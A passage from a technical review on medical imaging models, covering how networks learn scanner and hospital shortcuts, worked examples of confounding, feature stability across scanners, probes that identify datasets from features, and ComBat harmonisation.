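| Hand-engineered, whole tumour, TabPFN | Tumour | 0.686 | 0.587 | 0.538 |
| Hand-engineered, by slice, random forest | Tumour | 0.622 | 0.546 | 0.580 |
| Curia-2, logistic regression | Lungs | 0.535 | 0.616 | 0.576 |

Neukirch and colleagues recommend the first combination as a safe default because it had the best average rank over the three tasks. However, the hand-engineered features in the second row had a slightly higher average AUC (0.604 against 0.598), so the results do not clearly favour either approach. The best approach also differed by task, with hand-engineered features scoring highest for tumour stage (0.722) and Curia scoring highest for tumour type (0.632).

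All of these AUCs are low, and the 0.543 for survival is barely better than guessing. Even so, they are probably overestimates, because the group tried well over a hundred combinations and ranked them on the same patients it used for the reported scores. The survival scores are especially uncertain, since only 63 patients in the second collection had a known two-year outcome.

The best and worst feature sources differed in AUC by about 0.1 on average. The choice of classifier mattered about as much or slightly more. For tumour stage, the tumour outline mattered most, with an average difference of 0.18. This makes sense because stage depends partly on size, and the outline shows where the tumour ends. Neukirch and colleagues call the fourth combination a competitive alternative when no outline is available. It is competitive for survival and tumour type, but its AUC of 0.535 for stage is barely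 better than chance.

A fourth task in the benchmark, sorting tumours into large and small, heavily favoured hand-engineered features. The researchers point out that this happened because they had calculated the correct answers from the same outlines that those features use, so the result should not count in the comparison.

### Where formulas are still in use

Deep learning has largely replaced hand-engineered features for finding lesions and reading common types of image. It now dominates lesion detection and cancer prediction on digital mammograms, according to *Topological Conditioning for Mammography Models via a Stable Wavelet-Persistence Vectorization* (2025). The same is true of retinal photographs and pathology slides. Screening programmes and pathology departments produce huge numbers of images, and a single slide contains thousands of patches to learn from. By 2017 one American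 institution had assembled more than 200,000 mammography examinations.

Researchers still routinely use hand-engineered features to predict a tumour's genetics, its response to treatment or a patient's survival. For these tasks, each patient supplies one label, often after years of follow-up, and hospitals may see only a few dozen suitable patients a year. *Automated Machine Learning in Radiomics* (2026) compares programs that build classifiers automatically, using ten datasets of 74 to 577 patients, all supplied as ready-made tables of hand-engineered features. In *Radiomics*, Shao, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider such features reliable in small or single-centre studies and easier to relate to biology, and they consider deep learning stronger with large samples from many centres. The claim about small or single-centre studies fits the comparisons above. The claim about biology, like the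 one about interpretability, holds mainly for simple features such as volume.

Hybrids persist partly because they often score slightly higher. *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes several, including classifiers for brain and breast tumours that combine formulas with features from a pretrained network. In the comparisons above, the added formulas mostly supplied information the network had not received, such as the tumour's true size or its position in the breast. If developers can give the network that information directly, the formulas may become unnecessary.

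In another kind of hybrid, a network outlines a structure and formulas then compute the features. Many groups use this approach because networks learn outlining well, since every voxel in a scan is a labelled example. *Quantitative imaging analysis in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* (Pradeep Kundur, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies of a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Of the 14 that tried to tell it apart from similar conditions, only one relied on a deep network alone. In one of the others, from 2025, AI-based software outlined the heart muscle on ultrasound, cardiologists checked the outlines, and the program PyRadiomics then helped compute 19,839 features. If a different ultrasound machine shifts the network's outline, many of those features can change at once, even though the formulas stay the same.

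## Why a network trained on images can learn the scanner

Nobody has to make a mistake for a network to predict disease from the scanner. Ordinary training can produce this result whenever three things are true:

- Training strengthens any cue that lowers the loss, wherever the cue comes from.
- The image contains traces of the scanner, such as its noise, its sharpness or a printed label.
- In the training data, the scanner is correlated with the diagnosis.

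Under these conditions, using the scanner traces lowers the loss unless the rest of the image already determines the diagnosis. The condition about training describes gradient descent. The other two depend on the dataset, and groups led by John Zech and Marcus Badgeley found X-ray collections in which both held.

A causal graph, which draws arrows from causes to effects, shows where the correlation comes from. Illness changes the body, which appears in the image (illness → anatomy → image). Illness also affects how staff take the image, because a patient too sick to stand gets a portable X-ray in bed (illness → choice of scanner → image). Both paths carry information about illness into the pixels, and the loss does not distinguish between them. But the path through the scanner depends on hospital routine, which can change when the hospital buys a new machine.

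When images come from several hospitals, illness and scanner can be correlated even if illness doesn't affect which scanner is used. For example, a referral centre may have both sicker patients and a different scanner. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) presents a causal diagram of this case, in which a confounder affects both the diagnosis and a second attribute, and both of these affect the image.

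### A worked example with two hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans, and the images reveal which hospital they came from. The disease is present in 300 of the patients at A but only 30 at B.

A model that gives every scan from A a high score and every scan from B a low one uses nothing about the patient's body. It still ranks 300 of the 330 diseased patients high, a true-positive rate of 0.909. It also ranks 700 of the 1,670 healthy patients high, a false-positive rate of 0.419. For a model with only two scores, counting ties as half, the AUC is

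(1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.909 − 0.419) / 2 ≈ 0.745.

At either hospital alone, all patients get the same score and the AUC is 0.5.

Now add a real sign of the disease, visible in 4/7 of diseased patients and absent in 6/7 of healthy ones at both hospitals. By Bayes' rule, seeing the sign multiplies the odds of disease by (4/7)/(1/7) = 4, and not seeing it multiplies them by (3/7)/(6/7) = 1/2. The odds before looking are 300 to 700 at A and 30 to 970 at B, which gives these risks:

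| | Sign present | Sign absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital A** | 63% | 18% |
| **Hospital B** | 11% | 1.5% |

A patient from A without the sign gets a higher predicted risk than a patient from B with it. If a clinic flags every patient whose predicted risk is above 15%, it flags everyone at A and no one at B, so it misses the 17 or so diseased patients at B whose scans show the sign.

These risks are correct for the pooled patients, and a model that learns them gets a lower training loss. The next table gives the average cross-entropy loss and the AUC for each choice of cues. The last column is for a hypothetical new hospital that has both types of scanner and assigns patients to them at random.

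| Cues used | Loss, pooled data | AUC, pooled data | AUC, A or B alone | AUC, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.448 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Sign only | 0.384 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Hospital only | 0.373 | 0.745 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Both | 0.319 | 0.838 | 0.714 | 0.607 |

Using the hospital alone lowers the loss more than using the sign alone. The model that uses both scores best in internal validation on the pooled data, but at the new hospital it does worse than the model that uses only the sign. Testing it separately at A and B would show that the pooled AUC of 0.838 is inflated, but not how far the AUC could fall at other hospitals.

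### What each remedy changes

Each remedy tries to make one of the three conditions false:

| Condition | Remedy | What the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|
| The image reveals the scanner | Use the same scan settings everywhere; adjust images so that scanners look alike (harmonisation); crop out labels and borders | Knowing what the traces are |
| The scanner is correlated with the diagnosis | Collect similar patients on every scanner, or repeat the rarer combinations during training (rebalancing) | A record of the scanner, and both diseased and healthy patients on each one |
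| Training rewards any useful cue | Add a penalty when learned features reveal the scanner, or change the loss in another way | Usually a record of the scanner, and more computing |

Müller and Berens compared several of these remedies on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder. They selected training images so that in 95% of them, patients with fluid around the lungs were of one sex and patients without it were of the other. An ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.79 on the original test set, but 0.46 on a test set with the pairing reversed. Rebalancing raised these figures to 0.88 and 0.84.

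They also tried adversarial training, in which a second classifier is trained to predict the patient's sex from the learned features while the network is trained to make it fail. This reached only 0.64 on the reversed test. Combining rebalancing with a penalty on statistical dependence between disease features and sex features gave 0.85, barely better than rebalancing alone. The combined method did remove more information about sex, which a simple classifier could recover from the disease features with 54% accuracy, compared with 67% after rebalancing alone (chance is 50%).

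These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew the confounder and had it recorded for every image. Rebalancing also needs some examples of each combination of diagnosis and confounder. Müller and Berens point to a widely used COVID-19 collection in which almost all positive cases came from one source, leaving little to rebalance. They also warn that a network may switch to another shortcut once training suppresses the first.

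### Why some cues are learned first

The two-hospital calculation explains why a network would use the scanner as well as the sign, but not why it might learn the scanner first or learn almost nothing else.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned position instead of shape, which no test with the original layout could have revealed. It did well on new images with that layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

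Geirhos and colleagues attribute how easily a network learns a rule to the combination of its architecture, training data, loss and optimisation method. A convolutional network, for instance, could not have learned the position shortcut in their example, because its design makes it insensitive to position.

The update rule given earlier for a network's last layer, in which the slope is (p − y) × h, shows how a network can come to rely on one feature more than another. Suppose a diseased patient has a scanner feature of 3 and a tumour feature of 1, and the predicted probability p starts at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the scanner weight rises by 0.15 and the tumour weight by 0.05. These changes add 0.45 and 0.05 to the patient's score, so the scanner feature adds nine times as much as the tumour feature. Once p reaches 0.95, p − y is a tenth of its original size, and the tumour weight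 grows much more slowly.

A scanner cue will be wrong for some patients, which slows its growth. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model with one real cue of strength c and one spurious cue of strength s. The spurious cue has the advantage when

s × (2α − 1) > c,

where α is the share of patients in whom it matches the diagnosis. If it matches in 95%, it needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the real cue. If it matches in 60%, it must be five times as strong.

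How easily a network can extract a cue from an image depends partly on how much area the cue covers. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this ease of extraction availability and distinguish it from how well the cue predicts the label. They drew a circle and a square in each image, gave each shape a colour that helped predict the label, and trained a standard 18-layer network. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when that shape was the worse predictor. Scanner noise covers the whole image, whereas a nodule one centimetre wide covers less than a thousandth of a typical chest CT slice.

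A network also needs little processing to detect noise. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added artificial cues to chest X-rays and attached simple classifiers to successive layers of the network. Faint noise across the image made these classifiers overconfident from the earliest layers, while small squares had a large effect only in later layers.

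*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules even when more complicated ones would also work. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built 50,000 training images by placing a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. The networks used only the digit, and swapping the photographs at random did not change their accuracy. In a separate test on artificial data, networks relied on a simple cue that allowed at most 95% accuracy instead of complex cues that allowed 100%.

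*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a similar result for a two-layer network. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither predicts it alone, while a third input, the shortcut, usually matches the label. Gradient descent learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut holds and zero on the exceptions. With more exceptions, preliminary simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the true rule too, but keeps the shortcut.

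A model can rely on a shortcut even when the real sign identifies every case. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a linear model trained on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always gave the right answer, another was ten times larger and right 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The model used the shortcut for most examples and fitted the exceptions by memorising their noise. It classified all the training data correctly but scored below 40% on a test set where the shortcut was usually wrong. The paper proposes losses that rise again when a prediction becomes too confident, so extra confidence on cases the shortcut fits no longer lowers the loss. Training with these losses requires no record of the shortcut.

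These experiments use artificial data with unusually clean cues, and changes to training can alter the outcome. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), the choice of nonlinear functions inside the network steered it towards either the digit or the photograph in images that combined the two. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports a way to find networks that use the photograph. A preference for simple cues can even help, depending on how strong the spurious cue is. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), which lists a scanner's imprint as an example of a spurious feature, compared optimisation methods on digits with an added spurious pixel. Standard gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon, which learns cues more evenly, did better when it was bright. An optimiser that protects against one scanner's traces may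 therefore make fainter ones easier to learn.

### Equal scores, different models

In the two-hospital example, the model with the best score has to use which hospital each image came from. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and gives the example of a skin cancer network that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the surgeons' judgements, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph, so a network had to use the marks to get the best possible score on the training hospital's data.

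*Underspecification* is a different problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on internal tests but behave differently elsewhere. One of these models may rely only on signs of the disease, but developers can't use the internal scores to tell which one.

D'Amour and colleagues tested this with a network that detects diabetic eye disease. They trained it ten times on the same retinal photographs, changing only the random starting weights for fine-tuning, and tested all ten versions on the four camera types used in training and on a fifth. The AUCs varied more on the fifth camera type (287 images) than on the standard test set (3,712 images), and by more than the smaller sample would explain (one-sided p = 0.007). Two versions also predicted risk about equally accurately on the first four camera types but differed markedly on the fifth.

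They repeated the exercise with ten versions of a network that classifies skin conditions, comparing accuracy across skin types on a six-point scale from lightest to darkest. For type IV, accuracy varied between versions more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03, 798 images). For types II, III and V it did not (p = 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42). With four such tests, there is about an 11% chance that at least one reaches 0.03 by luck, so this evidence is much weaker than the retinal result, and it concerns a property of the patient rather than the camera.

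Both experiments show that a good result on a new camera applies only to the set of weights that was tested. Neither identified which cues the versions used, so they do not show that any version had learned the camera. A developer who retrains the same code on the same images still has a new model to test. Many developers do not test even one version elsewhere. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found confirmed external validation in only 173 of 705 studies.

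### When the scanner is legitimate evidence

The scanner is informative because a patient at hospital A is ten times as likely to have the disease as one at hospital B. A doctor who ignored this would estimate risk badly. For predicting risk in the next patients at these same two hospitals, the model that uses both cues is the right one.

This defence depends on the link between scanner and illness staying the same. If hospital A opens a screening clinic and its disease rate falls to 3%, a patient there with the sign has a risk of 11%, but the old model still outputs 63%. Entering the hospital as a separate variable would be safer than letting the network infer it from pixels, because staff could see and update its effect.

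A doctor who already knows the local disease rate can also misread the score. Across both hospitals, 16.5% of patients have the disease, so a score of 63% appears to multiply the odds by 8.7. The sign itself multiplies them by only 4, and the rest comes from the hospital's higher rate. A doctor at A who starts from the local rate of 30% and applies the full 8.7 counts that higher rate twice and arrives at 79%.

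The defence is even weaker when staff send patients to a particular scanner because they already suspect the disease. A network that detects the scanner then mostly reproduces what they already suspected. It may add little for the patients nobody suspected, who have the most to gain from a second reading.

Collecting more scans does not necessarily solve the problem, because the scanner is informative. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the data. The total length is the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to correct its predictions, which grow with the number of examples. If a better rule takes 500 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bit per patient, it gives a shorter total description once there are more than 5,000 patients.

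The theory predicts that a learner with little data will use a simple shortcut. With more data it switches to the real sign, and with still more it may identify each image's environment and use that too. Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits with small watermarks that identified their source. The networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate sample sizes, then relied on it less as they learned the watermarks. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Digits are far simpler than scans, but the result is a reason to add patients from more hospitals before adding more from the same few.

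### How far formulas and outlines protect the older pipeline

A hand-engineered pipeline limits the image information that reaches the model. Outlining a nodule excludes printed labels, tubes and the edge of the X-ray plate, and none of the standard feature formulas can read text. Cropping gives a network some of the same protection, but Boland and colleagues note that it requires knowing where the likely shortcuts are.

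Outlining a nodule doesn't remove the noise or blur inside it, and texture formulas measure both directly. For example, independent noise with a standard deviation of one bin adds about 2 to contrast. In the sixteen-pixel patch used earlier, this noise would raise contrast from 2.67 to about 4.7 with no change in the tissue. Volume is much less sensitive to noise, but if readers at the hospital with more cancers draw larger outlines, volume will also partly reflect which hospital the scan came from.

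The later steps favour shortcuts much as a network's training does. If the scanner is correlated with the diagnosis, feature selection will favour texture features that reveal the scanner, and the classifier will use them. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased between easy and difficult cues and that the bias increased with depth, so a simple classifier offers some protection. But the model that relied on a shortcut in Puli and colleagues' experiment was ordinary logistic regression with fewer inputs than training examples.

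Its shortcut was ten times larger than the real cue. Rescaling every feature to the same spread, a common step in radiomics, would remove that advantage, but duplicate features can restore it. If a model is trained to keep its weights small, a hundred rescaled features with the same scanner trace are as easy to use as one feature ten times larger. A table of 1,500 overlapping texture features could plausibly contain a hundred such features. Dropping highly correlated features, as many radiomics groups do, therefore helps against shortcuts as well as overfitting.

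The clearest advantage of fixed formulas is that researchers can test them before training a model on them. They can scan the same phantom, a manufactured object of known composition, on two machines and discard the features whose values differ. A frozen encoder allows the same check because its features are fixed too. End-to-end training changes the features, so researchers have to test them after training and again whenever they retrain the network.

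## Measuring how much of the scanner remains in image features

Researchers look for traces of the scanner in image features in two ways. They scan the same object or person several times, on different machines or with different settings, so that a change in a feature comes from the scan and not from the body. They also train a probe on ordinary patient scans and test whether it can identify the scanner, hospital or dataset from the features alone. Repeated scans isolate the effect of the machine but usually involve a few dozen people at most. Probes can use scans from thousands of patients, but patients at different hospitals differ in age and illness as well as in scanner.

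### Scoring agreement between two scans

Ordinary correlation does not show whether two scanners give the same values. Suppose five patients have a texture contrast of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on one scanner and 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on another. The correlation is a perfect 1.0, yet a cut-off chosen on the first machine would misclassify some patients on the second. The *concordance correlation coefficient* (CCC), which L. I. Lin proposed in 1989, penalises such differences:

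CCC = 2 × covariance / (variance on scanner 1 + variance on scanner 2 + (difference in means)²)

Here the covariance and both variances are 2 and the means differ by 1, so the CCC is 4/5, or 0.8. If the second scanner doubled every value instead, the CCC would be 8/19, or 0.42, and the ordinary correlation would still be 1.0. The CCC is 1.0 only when both scanners give identical values.

The CCC also depends on how much the patients differ. If their contrast values were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the same one-unit offset would give a CCC of 0.998. A feature can therefore look reliable in a varied group and unreliable in a uniform one, even when the scanner error is the same in both.

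Studies with more than two scans per object often use the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC). In the version that measures absolute agreement, it is the share of all the variation in a feature that comes from real differences between objects:

ICC = variance between objects / (variance between objects + variance between scanners + remaining error)

### Repeat scans of the same patients

Feature values can change a good deal even when the scanner model stays the same. *Test–Retest Data for Radiomics Feature Stability Analysis* (van Timmeren, Leijenaar and colleagues, 2016) compared two CT scans of each of 40 patients with rectal cancer, all taken before treatment on one model of Philips scanner. Only 9 of 542 hand-engineered features had a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) above 0.85, compared with 234 in a public collection of 27 lung cancer patients, each scanned twice within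 15 minutes.

Several things could explain the gap. The rectal scans were 5 to 19 days apart, long enough for a tumour to change slightly. The tube current, which affects noise, differed between the two scans for 17 of the 40 patients. The rectal scans also had 5 mm slices, compared with 1.25 mm for the lung scans, although resampling everything to 3 mm cubes made little difference. The study can't separate these causes, so 9 out of 542 doesn't measure scanner effects alone.

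It does show that a list of stable features from one organ and protocol may not hold for another. The two groups shared 36 of their 100 most stable features, about twice as many as expected by chance. Shape features were the most stable. Tumour volume, for example, had a CCC of 0.96 in the rectal scans. Other features tended to be more stable the more closely they correlated with volume, so selecting features by stability may keep some that measure little more than size.

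### Phantoms

A phantom may change between scans, even though it has no tumour that can grow. In *Photon-Counting CT Scan Phantom Study*, Dawi, Amouzouga and colleagues (2025) scanned a dry sausage and a wet sea sponge ten times each on a photon-counting CT scanner, a newer type that registers individual X-ray photons and produces sharper images. They called a feature stable if its standard deviation over the ten scans was less than 15% of its mean. With the best of five reconstruction settings, 90 of 93 features were stable in the sausage but only 65 in the sponge.

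The group used the same scanner for both objects. The sponge had sagged in its bag of water and its air bubbles had moved, so the sponge itself probably caused much of the instability. Sharper imaging also reduced stability, since all 93 features were stable in the sausage when the group used the scanner's standard mode, which records less fine detail. The 15% limit ignores how much patients differ. A feature that varies by 10% from scan to scan would pass, but would be of little use if malignant and benign nodules differed by only 5%. Because the group used one machine, the results show repeatability but not differences between scanners.

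In *Phantom-based evaluation of radiomics feature stability for low-dose CT lung cancer screening*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) scanned a life-size chest phantom with eight artificial nodules on five scanners from GE, Philips and Siemens. They computed 2,022 features and counted a feature as stable if its ICC was at least 0.95. Only 325 features (16%) were stable across the five scanners. When they changed only the tube voltage or the tube current on a single scanner, between 38% and 53% were stable.

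Each machine ran its own routine screening protocol because identical settings were not available on all five. The 16% therefore reflects differences in reconstruction software and slice thickness as well as hardware. Using different protocols is reasonable for a test of screening, since hospitals use their own, but it doesn't show which difference was responsible.

The eight nodules also make some features look more stable than they would be in patients. Their densities ranged from −800 to 100 Hounsfield units, with a standard deviation of about 390. By the formula above, a random error of 50 units between scanners would give mean density an ICC of about 0.98. Among real nodules whose densities had a standard deviation of 50 units, the same error would give an ICC of 0.5.

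Zheng and colleagues then tested whether stable features predict better. In 207 screening patients, a model built on stable features separated malignant from benign nodules with an AUC of 0.995, compared with 0.945 for unstable features. In 145 other patients, the AUC for predicting fast growth was 0.799 with stable features and 0.610 with unstable ones. That gap is large, but only 25 of the 145 nodules grew fast, and with 30% of patients held out for testing, the test group would have had only seven or eight of them. All the patients came from one hospital's screening study, so the comparison doesn't show whether stable features help a model keep working on another hospital's scanner, which is the main reason for choosing them.

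Learned features can be more stable than hand-engineered ones. In *Comparing Stability and Discriminatory Power of Hand-crafted Versus Deep Radiomics* (2024), Jimenez-del-Toro, Aberle and colleagues scanned a 3D-printed phantom containing normal liver tissue and several types of lesion under eight CT protocols. Features from a network pretrained on real CT scans for a different task were at least twice as stable as any category of hand-engineered features.

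A feature that always returned the same number would be stable but useless, so the group also tested whether the learned features could distinguish the tissues. They could, with an average score of 93.5%. This is good evidence against the idea that hand-engineered features are always the safer choice. But the network was a frozen encoder that had not been trained on labeled examples of these tissues. End-to-end training at a hospital where the scanner used is correlated with the diagnosis could produce much less stable features.

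### Volunteers who travel between scanners

Phantoms are a poor substitute for a brain, so MRI researchers scan the same volunteers on several scanners, a method known as *travelling heads*. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* describes ON-Harmony, one of the largest such collections. It contains more than 160 scanning sessions with 20 healthy people, each of whom visited six of eight scanners in Oxford and Nottingham. Nine of them also had five extra sessions on a single scanner. These repeats show how much a person's measurements vary on one scanner, and only variation beyond that baseline comes from changing scanners.

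In 2026, Rafael Navarro-González and colleagues used travelling heads to test brain MRI encoders, again with 20 people and eight scanners. According to *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026), Navarro-González's team found that an encoder's training made a large difference. Encoders trained to predict anatomy or age gave similar features for the same person on different scanners. Self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels, did not. These included BrainIAC, a foundation model for brain MRI. Navarro and others also reported that BrainIAC's features retain information about the site, in an abstract for the 2026 meeting of ISMRM, an MRI research society.

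One plausible explanation is that information about the scanner does little to help a network predict age unless age and scanner are correlated in its training data. Training a network only to describe or compare images doesn't favour discarding the scanner's contrast and noise in the same way. The volunteers allow a direct test of this because their brains hardly change between visits, but a test on 20 healthy people can't show how an encoder handles tumours or strokes.

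### Naming the dataset from its features

Testing features one at a time can miss small scanner effects that add up across many features. Suppose 100 uncorrelated features each shift by 0.3 standard deviations between two scanners that otherwise agree perfectly. Each feature has a CCC of 0.96 and would pass most stability tests. But when a classifier combines all 100, the average patients from the two scanners are 0.3 × √100 = 3 standard deviations apart, and the classifier can identify the right scanner for 93% of new patients. Real features are correlated, so the accuracy would usually be lower, but the example shows why researchers also test features together.

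Luu and Tuchinov ran the broadest such study of brain MRI, using 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets that covered tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke, epilepsy, dementia, Parkinson's disease and healthy people. They compared eight ways of turning a scan into features, using a set of 26 hand-engineered numbers and seven frozen networks, one with random weights and six pretrained. They then trained a logistic regression on each set of features to predict which dataset a scan came from. They measured its *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of its accuracies on each dataset, so random guessing would score about 0.06.

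Luu and Tuchinov also trained probes to recognise the MRI *sequence*, the scanner programme that determines which tissues look bright. The four sequences were T1, T1 after an injection of contrast agent, T2 and FLAIR, so guessing would score 0.25. The sequence was the only property of the image content recorded for every scan in all 17 datasets, and it is easy to recognise. For each of the ten datasets with more than one sequence, they trained the probe on the other 16 datasets and tested it on the one left out. The last column of the table gives the average score.

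| Features | What the network learned from | Dataset | Sequence, same dataset | Sequence, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 hand-engineered numbers | – | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Untrained network | Nothing (random weights) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| MedicalNet | Outlined structures on MRI and CT | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| SwinUNETR | Unlabelled CT | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| BrainIAC | Unlabelled brain MRI | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
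| BrainFM | Brain MRI with artificial changes in contrast and resolution | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 3DINO | About 100,000 unlabelled MRI, CT and PET scans | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SAM-Med3D | Outlined structures on about 22,000 CT and MRI scans | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Every set of features could be used to identify the dataset, with scores from 0.84 to 0.95. Deep learning did not create this problem, since 26 features computed from formulas scored 0.92 and an untrained network scored 0.94. The comparison favored the 26 features, though, because they included the original voxel size and raw intensity scale, which can identify a dataset without any information about the brain. For the networks, the researchers had resampled the scans to 2 mm voxels and rescaled their intensity.

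Saman Rahbar found a similar result in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a study of brain scans from a large autism project. According to Luu and Tuchinov, a probe could identify the scanning site about equally well from the features of a network pretrained on brain scans, one pretrained on CT, an untrained copy, and the raw image.

A dataset is only a rough stand-in for a scanner. Most of the 17 collections cover one disease and a limited age range, so a probe could distinguish a tumour collection from one of healthy adults by differences in the brains alone. Some datasets also had the skull removed from their images, which a probe could detect. Luu and Tuchinov have cleaner evidence from IXI, a dataset of healthy people scanned on several machines, where probes identified the scanner with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.85, compared with about 0.33 for guessing.

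### Why probes fail on a new dataset

The sequence scores fell sharply on unseen datasets, from 0.84–0.97 to 0.44–0.72. The table gives little evidence that dataset information in the features caused the drop. The dataset was easiest to identify from 3DINO's features, which also had the best sequence score on unseen datasets. It was hardest to identify from the features of a copy of 3DINO with random weights (0.79), and their sequence score on unseen datasets was only 0.50.

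Luu and Tuchinov then tested whether a constant offset in each dataset's features explained the lost accuracy. If it did, subtracting each dataset's average from its features should restore that accuracy, but doing so made no significant difference for any of the encoders. The test may understate the benefit of this correction because seven of the datasets contain only one sequence. Subtracting the average of a dataset that has only T1 scans also removes the information that identifies them as T1, and if such datasets stay in the training pool, they will distort the probe's training.

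The explanation they favour is that each dataset separates the sequences along different directions in feature space. Their measure, *direction consistency*, takes the average features of each sequence in a dataset and subtracts the centre of those averages. What remains is an arrow, or offset, pointing from the centre of the dataset to that sequence. The measure then compares these offsets between the new dataset and the training datasets:

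consistency = average over sequences of cos(offset in the new dataset, mean offset in the training datasets)

The cosine is 1 if two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, with two features and two sequences, if T1 scans in the training datasets lie at (1, 0) from the centre and FLAIR scans at (−1, 0), the probe learns to use only the first feature. If T1 scans in a new dataset lie at (0, 1) and FLAIR scans at (0, −1), the consistency is 0 and the probe does no better than chance, even though the two groups are as far apart as before. Moving the whole dataset to a new centre doesn't help. If the new offsets are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), the consistency is 0.6 and the probe still works, with less margin for error.

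Consistency predicted fairly well where the probes would fail. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.60 over 110 pairs of feature set and unseen dataset. Computing consistency requires the new dataset's labels, which accounts for some of that correlation. A version computed only from the training datasets still predicted how the feature sets ranked in accuracy on unseen data, with a correlation of 0.69, but there were only 11 feature sets, including three controls. BrainIAC was an exception. Its directions were about as consistent as 3DINO's (0.46 and 0.45), but the gaps between sequences were small compared with the spread within each sequence.

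Broad pretraining seems to help most. 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, which had learned from many organs and types of scan, beat the untrained network on all ten datasets, while the two brain-specific models did not do significantly better than it. Image preprocessing also mattered. MedicalNet's score on unseen datasets rose from 0.44 to 0.60 when Luu and Tuchinov used 3DINO's intensity scaling, and 3DINO's score fell from 0.72 to 0.62 when they used the standard scaling. This one-line change in preprocessing raised MedicalNet's score by more than pretraining raised the scores of most models in the table.

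The sequence is a much cruder property than a diagnosis, and probes did worse on a subtler property, the patient's sex. On ten datasets that recorded sex, they scored only 0.51 to 0.69 on unseen datasets, where chance is 0.50. 3DINO had no clear advantage on this task.

### ComBat and its limits

*ComBat* is the most widely used method for correcting features after extraction. It comes from genetics, where it adjusts measurements made in different laboratory batches. For each feature, it estimates how far each scanner shifts the average and stretches the spread, then reverses both:

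adjusted value = expected value + (measured value − expected value − scanner's shift) / scanner's stretch

The expected value is the overall average, adjusted for patient characteristics such as age. Estimates of shift and stretch are unreliable when a scanner has few patients, so ComBat pulls them towards values typical of that scanner's other features.

Suppose contrast averages 10 on scanner A, with a standard deviation of 2, and 14 on scanner B, with a standard deviation of 4. The common scale has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3. A patient with a contrast of 12 on scanner A and a patient with 18 on scanner B are each one standard deviation above their scanner's average, so both get an adjusted value of 15.

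ComBat can't separate differences between scanners from differences between their patients. In the earlier example, 30% of patients at hospital A had the disease and 3% at hospital B. If the disease raises a feature by 10 units, the hospital averages will differ by 2.7 units even with identical scanners, and ComBat will remove that difference as if it were an artefact. Researchers can preserve the difference by entering the diagnosis as a patient characteristic, but a new patient's diagnosis is unknown, and using the test patients' diagnoses is data leakage. Like rebalancing, ComBat fails if one hospital has only ill patients and the other only healthy ones. It also needs a batch of scans from a new hospital before it can estimate that hospital's shift.

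The method works on one feature at a time, so it leaves patterns that involve several features. Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, applied it to two frozen encoders for functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The data came from nine sites in a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The group trained a linear probe and a more flexible one, a support vector machine, before and after ComBat:

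| Encoder | Probe | Site, before | Site, after | Diagnosis, before | Diagnosis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM | Logistic regression | 93.9% | 27.2% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| BrainLM | Support vector machine | 89.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 68.4% |
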